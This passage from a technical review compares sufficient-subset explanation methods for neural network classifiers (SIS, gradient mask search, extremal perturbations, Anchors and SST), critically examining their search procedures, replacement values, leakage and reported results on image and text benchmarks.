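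SIS subsets were more likely to lie within the sentences people had marked when those sentences preserved the network's output (correlation 0.49). This is better evidence than agreement with people alone, because it suggests that SIS departs from human judgement where the network does. But the correlation is only moderate, and both measurements used the same average-word replacement.

The subsets also revealed a difference between two models with similar accuracy. A convolutional network trained on the same reviews often needed only general praise, such as "delicious" or "very nice", to predict a good aroma. The clusters for these two phrases contained no subsets from the recurrent network.

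### Removing 100 pixels at a time

BackSelect tries every remaining feature at each step, which takes far too long for a photograph with 89,401 pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced Batched Gradient SIS, which uses the model's gradients to choose many pixels at once.

The method gives each pixel i a value M_i, which is 0 if the pixel is present and 1 if it has been replaced. (This is the reverse of the mask in gradient-based search, where 1 means that a pixel is kept.) The pixel values are scaled so that their average is 0, and the model receives each value multiplied by 1 − M_i. The search then repeats two steps until no pixels remain:

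1. Compute the derivative of f with respect to every M_i in one gradient evaluation. This estimates how much f would change if each pixel began to fade out.
2. Replace the k pixels with the largest derivatives, because their removal should raise f the most or lower it the least.

By the chain rule, the derivative for a pixel is minus its value times the derivative of f with respect to that value, summed over the colour channels. The pixels that contribute most to the class by this measure are therefore removed last. Afterwards, the method restores the groups of k pixels in reverse order until f reaches τ. The researchers used k = 100 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

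The derivative estimates the effect of slightly fading one pixel, whereas the method removes 100 pixels completely, so the estimate can be wrong for pixels that work together. The final subset is still guaranteed to be sufficient, because the method runs the model on it. But the search doesn't test single removals, so Proposition 1 no longer applies and some of the last 100 restored pixels may be unnecessary. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that the subsets may be larger than those from the original algorithm.

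### Confident predictions from 5% of an image

The same study used both versions of SIS to look for "overinterpretation", in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. The researchers ran the original algorithm on three networks using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The subsets that preserved 99% confidence contained an average of 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, depending on the network.

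They also kept 5% of the pixels in every image, either the last that BackSelect removed or a random selection, and set the rest to zero. The table gives the test accuracy of the original networks and of new networks trained only on these sparse images.

| Network | Original, full images | Original, selected 5% | Original, random 5% | New, selected 5% | New, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
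| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images. Four people classified 100 images that showed only the selected 5% of pixels, and they got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. Their accuracy was 40.0% with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them.

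Neural networks are often overconfident, so the researchers also adjusted the networks' confidence scores to match their actual accuracy. The average subset grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18, both still far too small for people to recognise. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached 99% confidence. A network trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are tiny image changes designed to fool a model, also showed overinterpretation.

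On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay along the image borders. In an image of a pizza, they lay along the plate and the table, and in an image of a traffic light, they lay in the sky. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

The positions of the pixels are weaker evidence than their number, because they depend partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, Batched Gradient SIS also favoured the edges of the image, unlike the original algorithm on the same network. For ResNet20, the original algorithm at first picked many pixels along the bottom edge because of how it broke ties. When it broke ties at random, the selected pixels moved towards the centre.

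The researchers also found that correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had larger subsets than misclassified ones, and took this as a sign that small subsets go with unreliable predictions. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) later found the opposite on ImageNet, where subsets were slightly larger for misclassified images. That study used a different search method, ReX, on 15 networks, including Inception v3, and required only that the top class stay the same. Average subset size ranged from 5% to 25% of the image. Subset size is therefore not a dependable sign of an error across datasets and methods.

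### A fault of the explanation or a fact about the model?

Carter and colleagues argue that overinterpretation is a property of the models and their training data. If a network relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation has to show them, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions would mislead its users. The networks do give confident answers on almost empty images, but it is harder to show that the same pixels produced the answer on the full image.

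*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) describes a test of the gradient version of SIS on four random ImageNet photographs with five random labels, such as "shovel" and "gibbon". For every photograph and label, the search found pixels that the model assigned to the wrong label with over 90% confidence. These sets would not count as explanations in SIS, which only explains decisions that the model made on the full input. But if a search can find supporting pixels for any label, finding some for the actual label is weak evidence that the model used them. The test was small, and it used vision transformers, while most of the overinterpretation experiments used convolutional networks.

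The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this objection. The original networks did no better than chance on randomly chosen pixels, so they cannot classify sparse images in general, but they succeed on pixels that a search selected using their own outputs. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues infer that each network learns different patterns from the data, which would also explain this gap.

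Their main defence is the retraining experiment, in which new networks learned to classify the selected pixels almost perfectly. This suggests that the pixels carry real information about the class, but their positions can also carry information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifying whether an object is on the left or right of an image. If an explanation method marks the object's location, a new classifier can learn the answer from the shape of the blanked-out area, without using any pixel values. A fixed replacement value makes this easy because it shows which pixels are missing. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) reports similar leakage for several other explanation methods on artificial logic problems.

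BackSelect chooses pixels that support the class the original network predicted, for test images as well as training images. The new networks could therefore be learning to recover the original network's prediction. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, since each new network's accuracy was close to that of the network that selected its pixels. ResNet20 reached 94.9% when trained on pixels selected with ResNet18, which is higher than its 92.5% on full images and nearly the same as ResNet18's accuracy. ResNet18 reached only 92.5% when trained on pixels selected with ResNet20.

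Random pixels avoid this problem because their positions are unrelated to the class. New networks still reached 50% to 54% accuracy on random CIFAR-10 pixels. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 reached 64.5% with a random 10% of the pixels, compared with 71.4% with selected pixels and 77.2% for the original network on full images. When five guesses were allowed, random pixels did slightly better than selected ones, at 85.4% compared with 83.7%. Scattered pixels therefore contain a lot of information about the class, but these results do not show that networks trained on full images use it.

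Different replacement values might reduce the leakage. *Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) argues that a classifier cannot detect which features are missing if their replacements are drawn from the distribution of real data, given the remaining features. Wang and colleagues recommended the same distribution to make test inputs realistic. But the argument in *Hide&amp;Seek* treats the kept positions as fixed. SIS chooses them separately for each image, so the choice itself could still reveal the class. The 2019 paper chose averages so that the same input always produces the same result, and random replacements would lose that advantage.

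## How does gradient-based search find a region of an image?

Gradient-based search uses a mask that gives every pixel a weight between 0, which deletes the pixel, and 1, which keeps it. It adjusts all the weights together, whereas Anchors and SIS add or remove features. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced the method for image classifiers. The method requires the model's gradients, which Anchors and the original SIS do not need.

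Choosing a subset of pixels requires a yes/no decision for each one, and gradients don't help with yes/no decisions. In *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out that mask methods solve a continuous version of the problem instead. This produces a set of weights, which still has to be converted into a subset.

### Three ways to delete a pixel

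Fong and Vedaldi tried three kinds of deletion. For a pixel with value x(u) and weight m(u), the altered image contains:

- **Constant:** m(u) · x(u) + (1 − m(u)) · μ, where μ is an average colour.
- **Noise:** the same mixture, with a random value in place of μ.
- **Blur:** an average of the pixels around u, taken over a wider area the lower the weight is. At weight 0, the blur has a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

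(The printed formula for blur has the blur increase with the weight, which contradicts the other two and looks like a slip.)

Fong and Vedaldi use blur by default. If every weight is 0 or 1, this amounts to a baseline test whose baseline is a blurred copy of the image. The pixels outside the selected subset then still carry some information. Covert and colleagues note that blurring does not remove large, smooth objects such as mountains, so a small subset can pass the test partly because of the blurred pixels outside it.

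### Two games with different answers

The search can look for evidence in two ways, which Fong and Vedaldi call games. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score of class c. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. With f_c for the score and λ for the price of each pixel, the two objectives are:

deletion: minimise λ · Σ(1 − m(u)) + f_c(altered image)

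preservation: minimise λ · Σ m(u) − f_c(altered image)

Only the preservation game searches for a sufficient subset. In the toy model (a and b) or (c and d and e), with all features at 1, {a, c} is a correct answer to the deletion game because removing one feature from each bracket changes the output from yes to no. But {a, c} is not sufficient, because the output is also no when only those two features are kept.

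The illustrations and experiments in the 2017 paper mostly use the deletion game. In one photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the network, perhaps because spoons are more common than jars in the training images of that class. This is a useful discovery about the model, but it does not show that the spoon alone would produce the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi nonetheless describe regions from the deletion game, such as the face of a Pekinese dog, as "minimally sufficient parts".

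The choice of game also affects explanation size. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that deletion generally marks fewer pixels than preservation. They suggest that a small change to the image is often enough to switch the prediction from one dog breed to another, whereas preserving a prediction requires keeping enough evidence to support it.

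### The preservation game on the five-feature model

For the toy model, the mask has five weights, and the yes/no rule becomes a smooth function:

f(m) = 1 − (1 − m_a m_b)(1 − m_c m_d m_e)

This equals 1 if either bracket is complete and 0 if each bracket has a deleted feature. With λ = 0.1, the search tries to maximise f(m) minus 0.1 times the sum of the weights. At each step, it moves every weight by 0.1 times its slope, and keeps the weights between 0 and 1. The slopes for a and c are:

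a: m_b (1 − m_c m_d m_e) − 0.1

c: m_d m_e (1 − m_a m_b) − 0.1

The slope for b has the same form as the slope for a, and the slopes for d and e have the same form as the slope for c.

All weights start at 1. Both brackets are complete, so slightly weakening one of them doesn't change the output, and the first part of every slope is 0. Only the size penalty acts, and it lowers all five weights to 0.99. In the second step, the first part is 0.029 for a and b but only 0.020 for c, d and e, so a and b fall more slowly. The second bracket weakens first because a product of three weights shrinks faster than a product of two, and the output comes to depend more on a and b.

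| Step | Weights of a and b | Weights of c, d and e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 0.964 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.917 |
| 104 | 1 | 0 |

After step 5, the slope for a and b turns positive and their weights rise again. Once they are back at 1, the output no longer depends on the other three features, and the penalty pushes their weights down to 0. The mask converges to {a, b}, the smallest sufficient subset.

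However, the search never compares {a, b} with {c, d, e}, and its result depends on where it starts. If a and b started at 0.5 and the others at 1, it would settle on {c, d, e}. If all weights started at 0, they would stay there, because no feature can raise the output on its own. With λ above 0.5, the penalty for keeping a and b exceeds the gain of 1 in the output, so the best mask is empty.

The deletion game gets stuck on the toy model if all weights start at 1, because deleting a little of one feature changes nothing. Fong and Vedaldi start with part of the image already deleted, using the smallest central circle that removes 99% of the score, measured against a fully blurred image.

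### Masks that exploit the network's weaknesses

An image has far more weights than the toy model, so the search has more freedom to create patterns that almost never occur in photographs. Neural networks can react strongly to such patterns, and a search that follows the gradients tends to find them, much as an adversarial attack does. Fong and Vedaldi show a mask that drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that added sharp-edged shapes to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Both made the network fail to recognise the image, which is the aim of the deletion game, but neither marked the evidence for the class. Constant colours and noise cause this more easily than blur because they create sharp contrasts.

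Wagner and colleagues measured the extent of this problem on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They started with an almost empty mask and searched for pixels that supported a class not visible in the picture, usually the one the network considered least likely. Without a size penalty or any defence, the search succeeded for every photograph on all four networks. From a picture of an agama, a kind of lizard, it produced an image that a network classified as a limousine with probability 1. The masks had a separate weight for each colour channel of each pixel, which gave the search a lot of freedom. The earlier test of gradient-assisted SIS also suggests this weakness, since it found support for wrong labels in four photographs.

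Fong and Vedaldi restrict the mask in three ways:

1. **Jitter.** The search shifts the image and mask against each other by a small random amount, up to three pixels, and optimises the average score. A pattern that works only in one exact position no longer helps.
2. **A smoothness penalty.** The objective includes λ2 times the sum of the cubed differences between neighbouring weights, which makes fine patterns expensive.
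3. **A low-resolution mask.** The search adjusts a grid of only 28 × 28 weights, enlarges it eightfold and blurs it. It therefore controls 784 numbers instead of one for each of 50,176 pixels.

The default settings for the GoogLeNet network are 300 steps, a learning rate of 0.1, a size penalty of λ1 = 10^-4 and a smoothness penalty of λ2 = 10^-2.

To check that the restricted masks mark real evidence, the researchers blurred them further, converted them to zeros and ones, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The score fell quickly as they raised the cut-off, whether they deleted pixels with a constant, noise or blur. The search had used only blur, so this is good evidence that the masks did not depend on quirks of one kind of deletion. The experiment does not test whether the marked regions are sufficient. The method did poorly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute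 to the two penalties that restrict the masks.

### From weights to a subset

Turning a mask into a subset requires choosing a cut-off and keeping the pixels whose weights reach it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the search in the toy example returns all five features if it stops after 53 steps, but only {a, b} if it stops after 54. Explanation size can therefore depend on the cut-off and the number of steps as well as on the model.

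The smoothness penalty makes the cut-off more important because it favours gradual edges. With the default settings, if the weights in one row of the 28 × 28 grid drop from 1 to 0 in a single step, this adds 0.01 to the smoothness penalty. A drop in four equal steps adds a sixteenth of that, about 0.0006. The three partly kept cells in between add 0.00015 to the size penalty, so the gradual edge still has a much lower total penalty.

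Suppose the preservation game keeps a patch of 6 × 6 cells, surrounded by three rings with weights of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The size of the explanation then depends on the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Cells kept | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 36 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 12.8% |
| 0.2 | 144 | 18.4% |

There is no standard cut-off. Fong and Vedaldi found that values between 0.2 and 0.6 tended to cover the important part of the image, but 0.1 worked best when they used masks to draw boxes around objects. Wagner and colleagues used a cut-off of 4% of the largest weight to mark signs of disease in photographs of the retina. All of these were deletion masks, used for different purposes.

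Applying a cut-off to the mask also changes the input. A pixel with a weight of 0.4 was partly visible during the search, but after the cut-off it is either fully visible or removed. The resulting subset may not keep the score high even if the mask did, so it needs to be tested separately.

Bassan and colleagues call their version "gradient search", or GS. In the main text of their paper, they describe it only as a vision-based technique from Fong and Vedaldi, and don't say which game or cut-off they used. Both choices could change the size of the GS subsets considerably.

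### Fixing the area in advance

The objective with penalties has another drawback, which its inventors came to see as a serious one. It adds up a score, an area and a measure of smoothness, and these have no common unit. Different values of λ1 and λ2 give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area first and look for the mask of that area that gives the highest score:

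m_a = the smooth mask with area a that maximises Φ(altered image)

Here Φ is the network's raw score for a class, before it is converted into a probability. The researchers repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the image. They choose the smallest area whose mask scores at least as high as the full image, and call the result an extremal perturbation. On the toy model, no single feature gives a yes, but {a, b} does, so the smallest area is two features out of five.

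To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's weights from lowest to highest and penalises the sum of their squared differences from a target list of zeros followed by ones. For two features out of five, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The mask that keeps only a and b matches it exactly. A mask with all five weights at 0.4 has the same total weight but a penalty of 1.2. This penalty pushes weights towards 0 or 1 while controlling the area, so the cut-off matters much less.

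Fong and colleagues smooth the mask by setting each weight to the largest contribution from any nearby weight, where contributions fade with distance. This prevents abrupt changes in the mask but keeps a weight of 1 at 1, whereas ordinary smoothing would average it with lower neighbours and pull it below 1. The search starts with the full image and takes 1,600 steps for each area.

"Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks" argues that an extremal mask is informative because no smaller mask reaches the same score. This argument holds only if the search finds the best mask for every area, which gradient methods cannot guarantee. The search also tries only a coarse list of areas. If keeping 10% of the image fails to reach the required score and keeping 20% succeeds, the smallest sufficient area could be anywhere in between, so the method can report almost twice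 the necessary area.

The pass mark also differs from the sufficiency tests described earlier. Requiring the full image's score is stricter than necessary if the network would still predict the class at a lower score. But reaching the full image's score does not ensure that the prediction stays the same, since another class could score even higher. The experiments also used each image's correct class, which is not always the class the network predicted.

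Fong and colleagues used the method to check whether showing a network more of an image raises its score. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score of the best mask never fell as the area grew, up to the smallest sufficient area. This is consistent with the earlier examples in which adding a feature destroys sufficiency, because the search chooses a new mask for each area and can avoid harmful pixels. It also compared only a few areas per image.

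### Later changes to the mask and the filling

Instead of using smoothness rules, Wagner and colleagues guard against artefacts by blocking gradients that would activate a neuron more strongly than the original image did. The altered image can therefore contain only features that the network had already detected in the same place. In the test with absent classes, this reduced the success rate from 100% to between 0 and 0.2%. The masks can be as fine as single pixels and treat each colour channel separately. For school buses, the preserved pixels were mostly yellow. When the researchers swapped the colour channels, the network still recognised 83.3% of minivans but only 8.3% of school buses.

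Their preservation game also chooses λ in a way that suits sufficient subsets. It tries up to 13 values, from 10^-4 down to 10^-10, and stops when the target class has the highest probability. This stopping rule ties the size penalty to the prediction, but it tests the weighted mask, not the subset left after a cut-off.

FIDO-CA, as Covert and colleagues describe it, uses the preservation game but fills the deleted area with content from a generative model. Dabkowski and Gal avoided the search by training a second network to predict a mask in a single pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the prediction is nearly instant but that the method adds another model whose own validity needs checking.

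SEAMS, a recent method introduced in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), makes the region's area part of the search. It gives the mask a budget α, which limits the mask's average weight, and penalises α directly. Raising one pixel's weight leaves less for the others, so most weights end up close to 0 or 1. The search fills the deleted pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. The distorted copy makes up at most α of the mixture, so at a budget of 2% the filling is at least 98% blur.

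On ten images and four networks, the average budget needed to preserve a class probability was 1.0% to 1.7%. With blur as the filling, the target class kept an average probability of 0.85 to 0.96, depending on the network. Trędowicz and colleagues state that a region found this way is sufficient only with the filling used in the search.

A larger test filled in missing pixels differently, by estimating them from the remaining ones and adding noise. With the top 10% of pixels kept, one vision transformer gave the target class an average probability of 74.2% for SEAMS, 42.8% for iGOS++ (a mask search guided by integrated gradients) and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. A second transformer gave similar results. These figures partly reflect how each method ranks pixels outside its final mask. On 100 of the images, SEAMS scored 79.6% after 50 steps but 73.1% after 500, because the longer search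 produced a sparser mask that left more of the top 10% unranked.

When a picture shows several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, SEAMS often marks only one or a few of them, since these are enough to preserve the output. The choice is fairly stable for one network. After a cut-off of 0.5, two masks from different random starts shared about 60% of the pixels that either mask contained. Masks from two networks with different designs shared 13%.

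## What did the direct comparison of the three methods find?

On photographs, SIS returned the smallest subsets, gradient-based search returned the most faithful ones, and Anchors was the fastest. Bassan and colleagues found this by running all three methods on the same networks and scoring the subsets with the same test. A shared test is necessary because the methods use different replacement values in their searches. Anchors usually draws them at random, SIS uses averages, and gradient-based search usually uses a blurred copy of the image.

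The study included the three methods as baselines for its main subject, sufficient subset training (SST). SST trains a network to output a sufficient subset with each prediction.

### A network that outputs its own explanation

One of the two reasons Bassan and colleagues give for moving the work into training is that the search is hard. They prove that, for neural networks with ReLU activation, finding a cardinality-minimal subset is NP-complete under the baseline test, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. The problem is harder still under the robust and probabilistic tests. Even guaranteeing a subset at most n^0.99 times as large as the smallest, where n is the number of features, is NP-hard under the baseline test. They acknowledge that these worst-case results don't directly apply to the running time of approximate methods such as Anchors and SIS.

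The other reason is that keeping some features and replacing the rest often produces out-of-distribution inputs. A network's output on such an input may not reliably show whether the subset is sufficient. SST trains the network on these mixed inputs so that they are no longer out-of-distribution. Earlier work on text also trained models on partly hidden inputs, but it hid arbitrary words and so risked hiding the important ones.

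An SST network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One is the usual prediction. The other gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features that reach 0.5 form the subset S. During training, each input leads to two passes through the network:

1. The network receives the original input and outputs a class and a subset S.
2. The training program keeps S, replaces the complement, and runs the network on the altered input.

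Training then minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

L_pred is high when the first pass gives the wrong class. L_faith is high when the second pass gives a low probability to the class predicted in the first. L_card is the sum of the numbers in the second output, so reducing it removes features from S. Bassan and colleagues set λ to 1 and tried several values of ξ, which controls how strongly training favours small subsets. After training, the model produces an explanation in a single pass, without a search.

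The replacement values in the second pass depend on the test the subset should pass. They can be a fixed baseline, random draws, or the result of an adversarial attack meant to change the prediction.

### The networks and the attack

For the image experiments, the researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch for CIFAR-10 and started from a pre-trained ResNet50 for ImageNet. In the text experiments, the language model BERT labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For SNLI, it read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither.

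The MNIST experiments ran on four Intel Xeon processors. The other networks used an Nvidia A100 graphics processor and four to sixteen Xeon processors. Each search for an explanation had a ten-minute limit.

The main score for images is robust faithfulness, with a range of ε = 0.12 around each pixel's actual value. Nobody can try every combination of values in that range, so the researchers used projected gradient descent, a standard adversarial attack. It holds the pixels in the subset S fixed and starts the others at random values within the range. It then moves each of these a small step in the direction that makes the correct class less likely, and returns any pixel that has left the range to its edge. The subset passes if the prediction is still the same after ten steps.

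Bassan and colleagues let each pixel vary within 0.12 of its actual value as a compromise, because a smaller range would make the task too easy and a larger one would distort the images too much. The appendix gives a step size of 0.01, so ten steps can move a pixel by at most 0.10, although the range is 0.24 wide. A pixel that starts at the bottom of the range can't get back to its actual value. A later table lists the main CIFAR-10 result under a step size of 5/255, or about 0.02, but ten steps of that size still don't cover the whole range. Passing the test therefore shows only that one limited attack failed to change the prediction, and other values in the range might still change it.

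### Results on images

The table gives the average size of the subsets as a share of the image, the share of subsets that survived the attack, and the average time per explanation.

| Dataset | Method | Size | Robust faithfulness | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 0.11 |
| MNIST | SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 4.34 |
| MNIST | GS | 40.36% | 97.56% | 1.13 |
| MNIST | SST | 1.42% | 99.28% | about 10^-6 |
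| CIFAR-10 | Anchors | 20.88% | 86.47% | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SIS | 0.87% | 84.64% | 195.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | GS | 60.7% | 92.41% | 14.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | SST | 12.99% | 90.43% | about 10^-5 |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 20.29% | 88.94% | 118.6 |
| ImageNet | SIS | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262.42 |
| ImageNet | GS | 78.97% | 90.92% | 266.5 |
| ImageNet | SST | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 10^-4 |

Among the three post-hoc methods, Anchors was the fastest and SIS returned the smallest subsets on every dataset. GS was the most faithful on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and SIS on MNIST. No post-hoc method beat another on all three scores on any dataset. Anchors came closest on MNIST, where it returned smaller subsets than GS in a tenth of the time but scored 0.05 points lower on faithfulness.

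The faithfulness of GS is less impressive given the size of its subsets. Under the robust test, adding pixels to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient, so a method that keeps most of the image has an advantage. On ImageNet, GS scored 13.6 points higher than SIS but kept more than 500 times as many pixels. An explanation that covers 79% of a photograph also does little to locate the evidence.

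Some of the gaps may be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of images behind each score, but SIS reached the time limit on 0.14% of CIFAR-10 images, which implies at least about 700 images. With 700, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 1.8-point gap between Anchors and SIS on CIFAR-10 could then be noise, but GS leads both by too much for that. On MNIST, the three scores lie within 0.6 points. Their standard errors would be about 0.15 points if the researchers used all 10,000 test images, but about 0.5 points with 1,000.

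The robust scores are also surprisingly high for standard networks. On ImageNet, 77% of the predictions stayed the same even though the attack on the SIS subsets could change 99.85% of the pixels by up to 0.12. Adversarial attacks with much smaller changes normally fool a standard ImageNet network on almost every image, and the published settings don't explain the difference. The paper doesn't report a score for the empty set, which would show how many predictions stay the same when the attack can change every pixel. Without that score, it is unclear how much of each result is due to the chosen subset and how much to the network's resistance to this particular attack.

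### Missing settings for the competitors

The appendix lists the learning rate for every network but gives no settings for Anchors, SIS or GS, which makes the explanation sizes hard to interpret. Carter and colleagues found that a different ImageNet network needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence, about 60 times the share that SIS kept here. A lower confidence threshold might explain much of the gap, but Bassan and colleagues don't state which threshold they used.

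Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies the game or the cut-off used for GS. The GS sizes of 40% to 79% therefore describe one unspecified version of the method, and are weak evidence that gradient-based search needs large regions.

### Results on text

For text, Bassan and colleagues used two tests. The baseline test replaces every word outside the subset with BERT's mask token, and the probabilistic test replaces them with random words. They ran Anchors in two versions, one of which replaces words with similar ones during the search. They also ran SST in two versions, each trained for one of the tests and scored on that test. They didn't run GS, which they describe as a technique for images.

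| Task | Method | Size | Probabilistic faithfulness | Baseline faithfulness | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Anchors | 1.12% | 89.1% | 39.6% | 22.42 |
| IMDB | Anchors, similar words | 1.16% | 89.14% | 23.37% | 19.65 |
| IMDB | SIS | 22.57% | 88.97% | 97.89% | 14.9 |
| IMDB | SST, baseline | 28.96% | – | 98.05% | about 10^-3 |
| IMDB | SST, probabilistic | 49.7% | 95.67% | – | about 10^-3 |
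| SNLI | Anchors | 10% | 35.24% | 40.24% | 94.78 |
| SNLI | Anchors, similar words | 18% | 28.55% | 33.94% | 160.92 |
| SNLI | SIS | 12.74% | 44.84% | 49.29% | 23.13 |
| SNLI | SST, baseline | 39% | – | 95.88% | about 10^-3 |
| SNLI | SST, probabilistic | 53.69% | 95.35% | – | about 10^-3 |

On IMDB, Anchors returned much smaller subsets than SIS but was slower, the reverse of the result on images. In a 250-word review, the average Anchors subset would have about three words and the average SIS subset about 56. The two methods were almost equally faithful under the probabilistic test, so the extra words did not help SIS there. SIS was far more faithful under the baseline test, which is the kind of test it uses in its own search, although the 2019 version used average word embeddings instead of the mask token.

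On SNLI, SIS beat the similar-word version of Anchors on every score. The standard version of Anchors had slightly smaller subsets than SIS but was slower and less faithful. More than half of the subsets from each post-hoc method failed each test. Anchors had a probabilistic score of only 35%, even though by default it searches for rules that preserve the prediction 95% of the time. This is probably because the search and the scoring test replace words in different ways.

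SST was much more faithful than the other methods on SNLI, but its subsets were also at least twice as large. On IMDB, Bassan and colleagues contrast SST's baseline score of 98.05% with 23% for the similar-word version of Anchors. SIS came much closer, scoring 97.89% with smaller subsets, so SST's only clear advantage over SIS on that test is speed. On their conference poster, they list "significantly smaller explanations" among the benefits of SST, but this holds only for some of the image results. On both text tasks, SST returned larger subsets than every post-hoc method.

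### SST explains a different network

SST did best on images. It beat Anchors, SIS and GS on every score on MNIST, and beat Anchors on every score on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was less faithful than Anchors and GS but used far fewer pixels. However, SST explained its own specially trained network, while the other three methods explained standard networks trained only to make predictions. SST's better scores could come from choosing better subsets, having a network that is easier to explain, or both. The comparison among Anchors, SIS and GS doesn't have this problem, because all three explained the same standard networks.

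The five-feature model, (a and b) or (c and d and e), shows how much the network can affect explanation size. Suppose a new model drops the second bracket and outputs yes only if a and b are both 1. It agrees with the old model on 29 of the 32 possible inputs. Under the robust test over all inputs, the smallest sufficient subset has 2.1 features on average for the old model and 1.25 for the new one, mainly because a single 0 in a or b now guarantees a no, whereas the old model needed a 0 in each bracket. The explanations are 40% smaller without any improvement in the search. If the old model was always right, the new one is about 9 percentage points less accurate.

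SST also reduced accuracy by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10, 4.7 on ImageNet and between 0.32 and 0.89 on the text tasks. On MNIST, accuracy rose by 0.15 points. Bassan and colleagues note that giving less weight to the two extra loss terms would preserve accuracy but could make the explanations worse.

The network itself probably contributes to the scores because of how it is trained. For the robust test, SST attacks the network during training and teaches it to keep its prediction. The researchers point out that this resembles adversarial training, which is meant to make networks resist attacks. A network trained this way should keep more of its predictions under attack, whichever pixels remain fixed.

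The second piece of evidence is an MNIST experiment with the baseline test, in which the researchers reduced ξ towards zero. The subsets settled at 50% of the pixels, and the part of the network that selects them hardly changed during training. Bassan and colleagues think the random starting values had selected an arbitrary half of the image, which was probably enough for the prediction. If so, the network could satisfy the faithfulness loss by learning to classify from those pixels, without learning to choose better ones. With larger values of ξ, the selection changes, but the network can still adapt to it.

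With fixed replacement values, the positions of the kept features can also reveal the class, as in the retraining experiments on SIS. An SST network could exploit this because it both chooses the subset and classifies the altered input. In principle, it could keep only the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one. Such subsets would be tiny and pass the baseline test every time, but the words in them would explain nothing. The IMDB subsets contained 29% of the words, so SST did not use this extreme strategy. The paper doesn't test for milder forms.

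The choice of settings also favoured SST. To make the comparison fair, the researchers searched separately for the best settings of each network. They selected standard networks by accuracy alone, but SST networks by a combination of accuracy, faithfulness and subset size. SST was therefore tuned to the scores used in the comparison, while the paper reports no such tuning for Anchors, SIS or GS.

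The size of SST subsets varies a lot between training runs. The researchers trained ten CIFAR-10 networks with different step sizes in the attack. Faithfulness stayed between 89.2% and 90.8%, but the average subset ranged from 7.2% to 19.7% of the image, with no clear trend. All ten averages are below the 20.88% for Anchors, though the largest is close to it.

That narrow lead disappeared when SST had to choose patches of 2 × 2 pixels instead of single pixels. Patches are closer to the superpixels that Anchors normally selects. The average CIFAR-10 subset grew to 22.93%, slightly larger than for Anchors, although its faithfulness of 91.74% was still higher. The network lost 4.54 points of accuracy. On MNIST, faithfulness fell to 90.53%, below all three post-hoc methods. The researchers reused the settings they had chosen for single pixels and expect a new search for settings could improve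 these results.

The paper doesn't report running Anchors, SIS and GS on the SST networks, which would separate the effect of the network from that of the subset. If their scores rose to the level of SST, the network would explain the difference. The distinction also matters in practice, because someone who needs to explain a model already in use can apply a post-hoc method to it, while SST would require replacing it with a new model that may make different predictions.

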